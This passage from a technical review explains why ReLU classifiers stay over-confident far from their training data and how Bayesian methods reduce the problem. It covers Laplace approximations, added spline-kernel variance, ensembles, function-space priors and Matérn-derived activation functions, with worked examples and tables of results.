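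Tang and colleagues propose training on blends of images instead of noise. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to turn each training image into a short vector. They then mix pairs of vectors that point in very different directions, decode the mixtures into ambiguous images and train the classifier to assign equal probability to every class for these images. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered mean confidence to 13.2% on house numbers and 64.8% on CIFAR-100, but raised the test error from 5.8% to 7.5%.

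On ImageNet, the same method lowered confidence on unfamiliar images by 3 to 9 percentage points, but raised confidence on the test images to 88.9%, which is 15 points above the accuracy of 73.6%. The gap for the ordinary network was less than 4 points. Tang and colleagues report a calibration error of under 3% for their method on ImageNet. The usual calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over bins, and it can't be smaller than the overall gap. At least one of these figures must therefore be wrong or come from a different evaluation.

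### Drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues argue that the common view of networks as erratic and over-confident on unfamiliar inputs is misleading when the inputs have many dimensions. They base this on how predictions drift towards the constant prediction with the lowest training loss, which for a classifier is the class proportions.

With ten equally common classes, a network whose output drifts completely to the best constant prediction would have a confidence of 10%. When some classes are more common than others, that confidence can be high. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, such a network will classify any unfamiliar scan as healthy with 95% confidence.

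Most of their tests use shifts that don't change the correct label. The inputs include CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise or blur, ImageNet objects in artistic renditions or sketches, household objects as clip art, animals from new subclasses of familiar classes, Amazon reviews by different users, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and blurred faces. The networks are ResNets, a VGG-style convolutional network, and DistilBERT, a transformer for text.

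To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The score is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They then computed the average distance between the network's predictions and the best constant prediction, using Kullback–Leibler divergence when the network predicted a distribution. Over five training runs per setting, this distance generally fell as the score rose. The trend appeared with three loss functions, on both images and text.

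The regression networks predict a mean and a variance, and the best constant prediction has a large variance because it must cover all the training targets. The predicted variance increased with the shift, so the outputs moved towards this constant rather than towards zero. This is evidence against the explanation that outputs simply get smaller, which could also account for uniform class probabilities, since equal logits produce them.

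Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the features in the later layers. Each layer multiplies its features by a weight matrix and adds biases. Training aligns the features of familiar inputs with a few directions that the matrix amplifies. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so the contribution of these features shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues zeroed the input to a late layer, so that only the biases determined the output, the output was close to the best constant. They found that the features of unfamiliar inputs also shrink in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

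The exceptions fit this mechanism. Digits altered to mislead an MNIST classifier produced larger features than ordinary digits and moved its predictions away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring moved predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away. The noise enlarged the features and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore strengthen a feature the network relies on, and under this mechanism the same could also happen in other tasks.

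The measurements have some weaknesses. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only shifted examples that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may exaggerate the drift. The unfamiliarity score can also be high for harmless differences, for instance when a test set contains only one common type of training image. Finally, distance from a constant doesn't show whether a network is over-confident, because it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. If accuracy falls faster than confidence, a network can drift towards the constant and become more over-confident at the same time.

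Kang and colleagues tested more directly whether the drift is useful by training networks to predict the reward for each option in a decision task. The network could classify an image or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the probability of being right, the expected reward for classifying is 5p − 4, so classifying is worthwhile only when p exceeds 80%. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so drift towards it favours abstention.

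On four datasets, these networks abstained more often as the shift grew. Their rewards were much closer to those of an ideal policy calibrated on the shifted data than to those of a standard classifier that always answered. So the drift was large enough to improve decisions under mild shifts, if the loss function made the constant a cautious choice.

### How both findings can be true

Both sets of results show confidence falling on unfamiliar images. Tang and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence at 98.0% on its test set and 84.2% on house numbers. Complete drift would have lowered it to 10%, so the actual drop was less than a sixth of the full one. The ImageNet network's drop was between 39% and 55% of the full one on the five unfamiliar sets. A network can therefore become less confident on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues observe, and still be far too confident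 about them.

Networks are nearly certain about scaled noise for a different reason. Scaling changes an image's length as a vector, while Kang and colleagues change what the image contains. Suppose a two-class network produces a logit gap of 6 for a typical familiar image and 2 for an unfamiliar one. Its confidence is 99.8% on the familiar image and 88% on the unfamiliar one. If the biases are negligible, multiplying the unfamiliar image by 5 raises its gap to 10 and the network's confidence to 99.995%. The unfamiliar features are still weaker than those of a familiar image scaled by the same factor, but the softmax confidence depends only on the logit gap for the current image.

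Rocha and colleagues also conclude that the results describe different regimes. They restrict the claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and note that softmax probabilities cannot diverge. This resolves the question for regression but not for confidence, because a diverging logit gap pushes a bounded probability to 1. They also argue, usefully, that drift towards a constant is the more dangerous failure in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average value than an absurdly large one.

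The number of input dimensions may matter too. Ziomek and colleagues note that their proof of unbounded growth uses training inputs that all point in similar directions, whereas in high dimensions most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles. They also suggest that the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network is almost constant for such inputs if their length is moderate. But the cosine similarity between two images with non-negative pixel values is never negative, and is often well above zero unless preprocessing subtracts the mean. The argument therefore applies better to centred data than to raw images.

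### Varying the normalisation or the activation

Hein et al. and Tang et al. show that standard classifiers are over-confident on unfamiliar images. Neither study changes the activation or the normalisation while holding the rest fixed, so their results can't establish whether ReLU, or the prior it induces, causes the over-confidence.

Kang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained three versions of each, with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither, and kept all other settings the same. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the features shrank in a similar way in all three versions. Layer normalisation bounds the features as inputs grow arbitrarily large, but it made little difference to this shrinkage within the pixel range.

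Layer normalisation improved predictions on unfamiliar faces in an experiment by Ziomek and colleagues. They trained small networks to estimate age from the features of a fixed ResNet, using faces from four ethnic groups, and tested them on faces from the dataset's remaining category. Networks with layer normalisation before the first hidden layer reached an R² of 0.47 on the new faces. Networks without any normalisation did clearly worse there, although all versions performed about equally on the familiar groups. The experiment isolates the effect of normalisation under a mild shift, but it measures prediction error rather than confidence.

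Grefsrud and colleagues isolate the effect of the activation function by replacing ReLU with tanh on their two-dimensional data. At distances of 80 or more from the origin, well beyond almost all the training points, the ReLU networks usually gave one class a probability of almost 1, while a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel gave about 0.5. A search over learning rates and network sizes produced some ReLU networks with less extreme probabilities, but these had mostly failed to learn the task.

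Some of these results are averages over an ensemble of 20 networks rather than predictions from one. This hardly matters for ReLU, because if the average probability of a class is above 99%, every network in the ensemble must give that class more than 80%.

With tanh, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.8 and varied widely with direction. An ensemble average of 0.8 is harder to interpret, since it could come from 20 networks that each output about 0.8, or from 16 that output nearly 1 and four that output nearly 0. Disagreement within the ensemble rose with distance on only one of the two datasets, and only with at least 1,000 training points. Changing the activation removed the near-certainty in this experiment, but it didn't bring the predictions back to 0.5 or make the uncertainty reliable.

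In the dataset whose log-odds are linear in the distance, the true probability of the likelier class is almost 1 at these distances. The tanh networks were therefore less accurate there than the ReLU networks, even if their lower confidence suited the lack of nearby data better. Grefsrud and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with another dataset in which both classes have the same distribution, so the correct probability is 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the ensembles' predictions still varied greatly with direction and with the training settings. Since there was no real trend to continue, the departures from 0.5 came from chance patterns in the sample and the training.

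The Gaussian process kept its predicted probability close to 0.5 on this dataset, but its uncertainty about that probability fell to almost zero everywhere. Grefsrud and colleagues tune the kernel's prior variance to the data, and when the classes are indistinguishable, the best-fitting variance shrinks towards zero as the number of observations grows. The model still reverts to its prior far from the training data, but the tuned prior has almost no uncertainty.

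## What averaging over the weights corrects

Most of the networks measured so far had one fixed value for each weight. A BNN has a distribution over its weights, so it produces a range of logits at each input and averages the resulting class probabilities. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that this averaging keeps a two-class ReLU network from becoming completely certain far from its data. The drop in confidence depends on how quickly the spread of the logits grows compared with their mean.

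### From logit variance to confidence

With two classes, one logit f is enough, namely the difference between the two outputs. The probability of the first class is sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Suppose that at some input the distribution over weights makes f Gaussian, with mean m and variance v. The average of sigmoid(f) has no closed form. However, sigmoid(f) is close to Φ(f√(π/8)), and the average of that function over a Gaussian is again a value of Φ. Converting the result back to a sigmoid gives

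average probability ≈ sigmoid(z), where z = m/√(1 + πv/8)

A mean logit of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995% when v = 0, 83% when v = 100 and 62% when v = 1,000. Since z always has the same sign as m, the predicted class never changes, so under this approximation the averaged network is exactly as accurate as the original.

### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Kristiadi and colleagues study Gaussian approximations to the intractable posterior over the weights. Their main example is the Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the loss there. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights well and the Gaussian is narrow.

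The cheapest version treats only the output layer as uncertain. Let φ(x) be the features in the last hidden layer, and let the output weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. Then

m = μᵀφ(x), v = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)

Far enough along a ray, a ReLU network stays in one affine region, so φ(αx) = αUx + c for a fixed matrix U and vector c. The mean m grows in proportion to α and the variance v in proportion to α². The square root in the formula for z therefore also grows in proportion to α, and the two cancel:

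z → μᵀUx / √((π/8)(Ux)ᵀΣ(Ux))

This is at most ‖μ‖/√(πλ/8) in absolute value, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of the weights in their best-determined direction. The confidence therefore tends to a constant below 1, rather than to 1 as it does for the fixed network. A similar theorem covers a Gaussian over the weights of all layers. Its proof approximates the network as linear in the weights, and its bound also depends on how strongly the weights affect the network's slope in the final region.

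The bound can be very loose. It guarantees a limit of at most 90% only if the standard deviation of the output weights is at least 0.73 times the length of μ in every direction. More training data usually narrow the Gaussian and push the bound towards 1, even if none of the new data are near the far input.

A Gaussian over the weights also doesn't guarantee that confidence falls with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that in a network without biases, |z| approaches its limit from below. Such a network is more confident about αx than about x for every α above 1.

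The width of the Gaussian depends partly on the prior variance of the weights. As this variance goes to zero, confidence returns to that of the fixed network. Raising it lowers confidence at every input, so a very large value makes the network under-confident about familiar inputs. Held-out familiar images aren't enough to tune the variance, because they carry little information about how confident the network should be far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore choose the value that gives a good fit on held-out images and high uncertainty on images of uniform noise.

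### Results on scaled noise

The first experiments used the two classes that were hardest to tell apart in each of four image datasets. The far inputs were 2,000 images of uniform noise multiplied by 100. The ordinary networks' mean confidence on these images was 98.8% to 100.0%. With a Laplace approximation on the last layer, it was 67.5% for MNIST and 50.6% to 53.5% for the other three datasets, close to the ideal of 50%.

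Confidence on familiar test images also fell, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% on the two MNIST digits. The predicted classes stayed the same, and classifiers usually separate two digits with far more than 79% accuracy, so the averaged network was probably under-confident on these images.

The theorems cover only two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks on the full datasets, with noise multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the networks' mean confidence on this noise. The diagonal approximation treats all weights as independent, and the Kronecker-factored approximation keeps some of the correlations within each layer.

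| Trained on | Ordinary network | Last layer only | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% |

Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian methods do well far from the data, but the last-layer method failed on MNIST. Its AUROC there was 0.096, so it usually gave the scaled noise higher confidence than real digits. The same method gave the lowest confidence on the other three datasets, so the limit that confidence approaches far from the data can evidently vary widely even when it is below 1.

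The far test images were also scaled copies of the kind of noise used to tune the prior variance, so the good results in the table may not hold in other directions in input space.

On unfamiliar images within the pixel range, averaging lowered confidence but hardly changed the ranking of images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method reduced mean confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. The method was fast, though, taking 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the Kronecker-factored approximation.

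### Why the limit can be close to 1

The same three researchers address the problem in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They attribute it to the mean logit and its standard deviation both growing linearly with α, so that the confidence converges to a value set by their ratio.

The earlier example with one observation, y = 1 at x = 1, shows how high that level can be. Under the ReLU prior without biases, the posterior mean at positive inputs was 0.99x and the variance 0.0099x². If we read the function value as a logit, z is 0.99 at the observation, which gives a confidence of 73%. At x = 10, z is 8.4 and the confidence is 99.98%. As x grows, z tends to 15.9 and the confidence to 99.99999%. The averaging in this example is exact except for the formula for z, yet the confidence is much higher far from the observation than at it.

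The formula even understates the certainty. When the logits are very large, almost every plausible function gives one class or the other a probability near 1, so the average probability of a class is the share of functions that favour it. The slope here is 9.95 standard deviations above zero, so the share of functions that have a negative slope and favour the other class is about 10⁻²³. The formula gives that class a probability of about 10⁻⁷.

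### Adding variance that grows faster than the mean squared

Their remedy is to add a second random function to the network, with mean zero and a variance that grows as the cube of the distance. They construct it from ReLU units that bend at regular intervals along the input axis. A unit that bends at c contributes x − c at every x beyond c and nothing before it. If each unit has an independent random output weight, and the units become infinitely dense while their individual variances shrink to match, the variance at x is

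ρ∫₀ˣ(x − c)²dc = ρx³/3

where ρ is the variance of the change in slope per unit of length. Mirrored units cover the negative inputs, and for inputs with several dimensions the kernel is an average over the coordinates. The result is a Gaussian process with a cubic spline kernel.

The added function has almost no variance near the origin, where Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig assume the data lie after centring and scaling. The data therefore barely constrain it, so one can add its prior variance to a trained network's posterior variance without further inference. The mean logits don't change. Far from the data, v grows like α³ while m grows like α, so z falls like 1/√α. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig prove that for any number of classes C, the confidence tends to 1/C in every direction, given the linear approximation of the network and a multi-class version of the formula for z.

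The table applies this to the one-observation example with ρ = 0.01.

| x | z, ReLU posterior | Confidence | z, with 0.01x³/3 added to v | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 72.9% | 0.99 | 72.9% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 99.98% | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 15.7 | 99.99998% | 2.7 | 93.7% |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 99.99999% | 0.27 | 56.8% |

The guarantee concerns only the limit, and here the confidence is slow to fall. With the added variance, it still rises until about x = 11.5 and stays above 99% from about x = 5 to x = 32. A larger ρ greatly reduces this overconfidence. With ρ = 1, the confidence peaks at 80% near x = 2.5, and the confidence at the observation drops only to 71.7%.

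The repaired prior is still non-stationary. Its variance depends even more strongly on position than that of the original ReLU prior, and the posterior mean m still grows without limit. The confidence nevertheless tends to 50%, because m/√(1 + πv/8) goes to zero, where v is the posterior variance. With an RBF prior, this ratio goes to zero because m shrinks while v stays constant, and with the cubic kernel it does so because v grows faster than m². So non-stationarity by itself doesn't cause over-confidence far from the data. The ReLU prior gives over-confident predictions there because its uncertainty grows no faster than its predictions.

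Far from the data, both priors give an averaged confidence near 50%, but the individual functions differ. Under the RBF prior, most functions have logits between −1 and 1, so each gives a probability between 27% and 73%. Under the repaired prior, the logits at x = 10,000 have a standard deviation of about 58,000, so almost every function gives a probability near 0 or 1, and about 57% of them predict the same class. Measures of epistemic uncertainty based on disagreement between functions would therefore be much higher under the repaired prior.

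Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig attribute the original problem to the finite number of ReLU features in a network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the variance of an infinitely wide ReLU network also grows only quadratically. The total variance of its slope is finite, so the variance of its output can't grow any faster. Under the spline prior the variance does grow faster, because the prior keeps adding bends at the same rate however far out one goes.

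A finite set of features does cause a related problem, called variance starvation. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes how a model with fixed basis functions can systematically underestimate uncertainty away from the data. Enough observations determine every coefficient, much as the single observation nearly fixed the slope in the example, leaving no uncertainty anywhere. The added spline units avoid this because those beyond the data are zero at every training input, so the data can't determine their coefficients.

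In experiments that multiplied test images by increasing factors, the last-layer Laplace approximation alone did not reach uniform confidence on any of the four datasets, and on MNIST its confidence stayed far above 10%. Adding the process made confidence uniform at fairly small factors and changed it little on unscaled images.

The spline variance is small near the data, so Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig also add such processes on the hidden layers' features. An unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training images there than in pixel space. The next table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five test sets of unfamiliar images.

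| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Ensemble of networks | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With added process, tuned on familiar images | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With added process, tuned on noise as well | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The gain on MNIST is large. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the gain comes from tuning on smoothed noise, but this tuning also made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. For CIFAR-100, even the best setting accepts 63% of unfamiliar images.

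### Ensembles and dropout

Many practitioners average over weights without computing a Gaussian. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network, switches off random units at prediction time and averages over repeated passes.

Ulmer and Cinà prove that neither method makes a ReLU classifier steadily more uncertain as one input feature grows. If every network's slope matrix in its final region has no zero entries, four measures of uncertainty approach fixed values: the largest average class probability, the entropy of the average prediction, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

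Under a slightly stronger condition, each network's confidence in one class tends to 100% far from the data, so an ensemble's average confidence in a class tends to the fraction of its networks that predict that class. If 12 of 20 networks predict the same class and the rest predict another, the confidence tends to 60%, and if all 20 predict the same class, it tends to 100%. The Gaussian over last-layer weights, by contrast, gives some probability to every set of weights, so at least a small share always goes to networks that predict another class, and the confidence tends to a value below 100%.

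Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, which is more than they prove. Their theorem shows that uncertainty can't keep rising, but not whether it settles at a high or low level. The uncertainty of an RBF Gaussian process also settles at a fixed value, and that value is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Their experiments partly fill that gap. On two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, dropout and an ordinary ensemble both produced large, open-ended regions of constant certainty, much as a single network did. The effect was weaker in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. This fits the vote-count picture, in which only disagreement among the networks can lower confidence.

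### Errors from approximate inference

The one-observation example shows that even an exact posterior can be over-confident, and D'Angelo and Henning's HMC runs on small ReLU networks support this. A poor approximation to the posterior can increase the over-confidence by leaving out weight settings whose predictions disagree.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, examine what a single Gaussian might miss. They draw 200,000 random settings of the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network and restrict the prior to those settings. For each setting, the posterior over the output weights is Gaussian, so they can compute the full predictive distribution exactly, as a weighted mixture of Gaussians.

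The mixture often had several separate peaks. With ten input dimensions, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably for some network and dataset sizes. With more dimensions, and about as many hidden units as training points, often only one did. When there are several peaks, an approximation built around one set of trained weights, such as Laplace, understates the uncertainty. Fisher and Marzouk point out that a single-peak approximation would still be too narrow even if a continuous prior filled the gaps between the peaks. Their test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the size of this error far from the data is unknown.

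In ReLU networks, the uncertainty from the Laplace approximation can also depend on an arbitrary scaling of the weights. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that this rescaling can still change the uncertainty when one chooses the prior variance in the usual way, by maximising an estimate of the marginal likelihood.

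They work through the example f(x) = c·ReLU(ax), with one observation at x = 1 and noise variance 1. With a = c = 1, their formula selects a prior variance of 2.4, and the function's variance at x = 1 is 0.83. With a = 10 and c = 0.1, which give the same function, it selects a prior variance of 100, and the function's variance becomes 1.00. Pal and Rai remove the ambiguity by first rescaling every unit to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights. Both settings then give the same answer, but far from the data the variance still can't grow faster than the square of the mean.

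Other choices can matter more. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, fitted a small tanh network to noisy samples of a sine wave and compared versions of the Laplace approximation by their negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. With the full curvature matrix and the prior tuned by marginal likelihood and gradient descent, the score was 0.90 when they predicted with the linear approximation of the network and 4.36 when they sampled weights and ran the actual network. A single result for "the Laplace approximation" is therefore hard to interpret without these details.

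A narrow posterior is especially misleading when its mean is wrong. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty for squared error as the variance of the correct posterior plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the correct posterior mean. Suppose the true function in the one-observation example came from the RBF prior. At x = 10, the ReLU model predicts 9.9 with a variance of 0.99, while the correct posterior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected squared error is about 99, a hundred times the ReLU model's variance. Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 uncertainty methods on 13 partly synthetic datasets for which they knew the correct posterior, and found that most methods tracked the variance term better than the total.

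### Specifying the prior over functions

An isotropic Gaussian, which gives every weight the same independent prior, is convenient but doesn't express any intelligible assumption about the function. Several recent methods instead start from a Gaussian-process prior and try to make a network follow it.

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, change both the training and the Laplace approximation. During training they evaluate the network at a fresh random set of context points, C, and add the penalty

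½(f(C) − m(C))ᵀK(C, C)⁻¹(f(C) − m(C))

where m and K are the mean and kernel of the chosen Gaussian process. The penalty is large when the network's values at the context points would be improbable under that process. After training, they linearise the network around its weights and compute a Gaussian posterior from the same prior, using a larger set of context points.

On two-dimensional classification data, the ordinary network and the standard Laplace approximation stayed confident beyond the data, while FSP-Laplace's mean returned to zero and its variance increased. FSP-Laplace can also use prior knowledge about the function. On atmospheric carbon dioxide data from Mauna Loa, using a kernel with trend and seasonal terms, FSP-Laplace had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 28.3 for standard Laplace with the same periodic input features and 35.7 for the Gaussian process itself. However,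 the Gaussian process had a better log-likelihood because all the networks underestimated the noise.

The image results depend heavily on the context points. Cinquin and colleagues measured how often a single uncertainty threshold correctly separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

| Method | Trained on MNIST | Trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Standard Laplace | 90.7% | 80.1% |
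| FSP-Laplace, random context points | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| FSP-Laplace, Japanese characters as context points | 97.7% | 99.4% |

With random context points, the function prior gave no advantage over standard Laplace. The improvement came from applying it at real images of another kind, much as most of the benefit of Rashid and colleagues' extra class came from training on examples of unfamiliar inputs. FSP-Laplace doesn't require labels for these images, or even information about whether they are unfamiliar, but someone still has to choose them.

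Linearisation also limits the posterior to combinations of the trained network's own features, and Cinquin and colleagues' method discards the part of the Gaussian-process prior that those features can't express. In a ReLU network, the features become linear along each ray. So even if the method reproduces an RBF prior well among the context points, the mean and standard deviation can again grow linearly beyond them.

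Methods that put the prior on the weights directly are similarly limited to a region of input space. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (Alberts and Bilionis, 2025) gives each set of weights a probability that depends on how plausible the resulting function is under a chosen Gaussian process. This requires an integral over the region, which the method estimates from random samples. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the earlier ridgelet prior needs matrix inversions whose computation grows with the cube of the layer width.

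Their construction requires the prior variance k(x, x) to have a finite integral over the region. For a stationary prior, the region must therefore have finite volume, and as with the ridgelet prior, the match holds only inside it.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) uses no prior on the network weights. The method draws made-up observations from a chosen distribution, mixes them with the real data using random importance weights, and trains a network on the mixture. Repeating this produces a set of networks. Where there are no real data, the networks keep disagreeing because the made-up observations differ between runs. As with context points, this works only where the modeller has placed made-up observations.

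One can also keep the weight prior simple and change the activation function. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) does this numerically, adjusting the activations of a wide network with one hidden layer until its random functions resemble those of a target process. Earlier attempts to do this needed deep networks with complicated weight priors, which made the posterior harder to learn.

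## Activation functions that are stationary near the origin

For some stationary kernels, one can derive a suitable activation by hand instead of adjusting it numerically. The resulting priors are approximately stationary near the origin, but their variance falls towards zero farther from it.

### Gaussian bumps and their envelope

The simplest case is the RBF network. Williams gave each hidden unit a centre u and the output exp(−‖x − u‖²/2g²), a Gaussian bump of width g. He drew the centres from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² in every direction.

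The kernel is the average, over all possible centres, of a bump's height at x times its height at x′. With c = (x + x′)/2 for the midpoint, completing the square turns this product into

exp(−‖x − x′‖²/4g²) · exp(−‖u − c‖²/g²)

The first factor doesn't involve u and is already an RBF kernel. The second is large when the centre lies near the midpoint. Its average over u is proportional to exp(−‖c‖²/(2τ² + g²)), which shrinks away from the origin because centres are rare there. Rearranging gives Williams's result:

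k(x, x′) ∝ exp(−‖x‖²/2M²) · exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2L²) · exp(−‖x′‖²/2M²)

where M² = 2τ² + g² and L² = 2g² + g⁴/τ². The outer factors are the envelope. The locally stationary prior in the earlier one-observation example had L = 1 and M = 3, which corresponds to bumps of width 0.69 whose centres have a standard deviation of 2.06.

The envelope flattens as the centres spread out. With g = τ = 1, the prior variance at a distance of 3 from the origin is 5% of its value at the origin. Increasing τ to 10 raises this to 96%, but at a distance of 30 the variance is still only 1% of its value at the origin. As τ tends to infinity, the kernel approaches an RBF kernel with length-scale √2·g.

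Spreading the centres also leaves fewer bumps near any input, so the output weights need a larger total variance to keep the functions at the same scale. Williams points out that this total becomes infinite in the limit of infinite spread, where the central limit theorem no longer applies and the process is not Gaussian. In practice, a wider region requires more hidden units.

*Towards Expressive Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes a prior in which the number of units varies. Each unit is a bump, and a Poisson process scatters their centres over a region at a chosen rate per unit volume, so a larger region has more of them. The widths of the bumps depend on the rate. As the region grows, the prior variance approaches a constant, the sum of the variances of the output weights and the output bias. There are no bumps outside the region, so the modeller has to choose a large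 enough region in advance.

With many inputs, the envelope can matter even among the training data. For 100 independent standard Gaussian inputs, the squared length ‖x‖² typically lies between 86 and 114. With g = τ = 1, the prior variance changes by a factor of more than 10,000 over that range. The centres and widths therefore have to scale with the number of inputs.

### The Matérn family

Functions from an RBF prior have derivatives of every order. Meronen and colleagues cite the statistician Michael Stein's argument that such smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes. The Matérn family has a parameter ν that controls it. With r = ‖x − x′‖, three members of the family are

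- ν = 1/2: exp(−r/ℓ), the exponential kernel;
- ν = 3/2: (1 + √3r/ℓ) exp(−√3r/ℓ);
- ν = 5/2: (1 + √5r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5r/ℓ).

The random functions have no mean-square derivative for ν = 1/2, one for ν = 3/2 and two for ν = 5/2. As ν goes to infinity, the kernel becomes the RBF kernel. The kernels differ most at short range. Over a tenth of a length-scale, the correlation falls to 0.905 for ν = 1/2, 0.987 for ν = 3/2 and 0.995 for the RBF kernel.

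### Derivation of the Matérn activation

Meronen and colleagues (2020) look for an activation that produces a given Matérn kernel. Their method comes from control theory, where engineers describe a random signal as white noise passed through a filter.

Consider a network with one input, incoming weights equal to 1 and biases spread evenly along the whole line. Its random functions are sums of shifted copies of the activation σ with independent random heights. The kernel is then

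k(r) = ∫σ(u)σ(u + r)du

up to a constant. The Fourier transform of this integral is |G(ω)|², where G is the Fourier transform of σ. The task is therefore to find a function whose squared transform is the spectral density of the kernel.

For the Matérn family with one input, that density is

S(ω) = q²(λ² + ω²)^−(ν+1/2), where λ = √(2ν)/ℓ

and q² collects the constants. Since λ² + ω² = (λ + iω)(λ − iω), the density splits into two factors:

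S(ω) = q² · (λ + iω)^−(ν+1/2) · (λ − iω)^−(ν+1/2)

Meronen and colleagues keep the first factor, which describes a stable filter, one that responds only after an impulse arrives and whose response then dies away. Transforming it back gives the activation:

σ(x) = (q/Γ(ν + 1/2)) · Θ(x) · x^(ν−1/2) · exp(−λx)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Θ(x) is 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise.

For ν = 3/2, the activation is proportional to x·exp(−λx) for positive x. Like ReLU, it is zero for negative inputs and starts rising linearly at zero. It then peaks at x = ℓ/√3, or about 0.58ℓ, and decays to 8% of its peak by x = 3ℓ. One can check the kernel directly:

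∫₀^∞ u(u + r) exp(−λ(2u + r))du = (1 + λr) exp(−λr)/4λ³

This is the kernel for ν = 3/2, apart from the constant. For ν = 1/2, the activation jumps to its maximum at zero and decays exponentially from there. As ν grows, the activation approaches a bell curve that moves farther to the right, which agrees with Williams's result for Gaussian bumps.

Different activations can give the same kernel, because the kernel determines only the magnitude of G. For example, the symmetric peak exp(−λ|x|) also gives the Matérn kernel for ν = 3/2.

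### From the derivation to real networks

The derivation requires biases spread evenly over an infinite line, but their actual prior is Gaussian with variance β². Meronen and colleagues state that the kernel is then the Matérn kernel times the same kind of envelope as before, with M² = 2β² + ℓ². They support this with a simulation of 10,000 units rather than a proof. This formula can only be approximate, because the activation's tail decays exponentially, which is slower than a Gaussian.

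The formula, derived for one input, also assumes that each incoming weight is −1 or 1, which causes a problem with more inputs. A unit that computes σ(w·x + b) is a ridge, constant in every direction perpendicular to w, whereas Williams's units are bumps. With two inputs, half of all units have weights of opposite sign and depend only on x₁ − x₂. Their outputs are constant along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so neither the correlations nor the variance goes to zero there.

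Gaussian weights remove these special directions but change the kernel. Meronen and colleagues note that the kernel keeps its short-range behaviour but not its tails. For ν = 1/2, ℓ = 1, weights of variance 1 and evenly spread biases, the correlation at a distance of 10 is 0.08, compared with 0.00005 for the exponential kernel.

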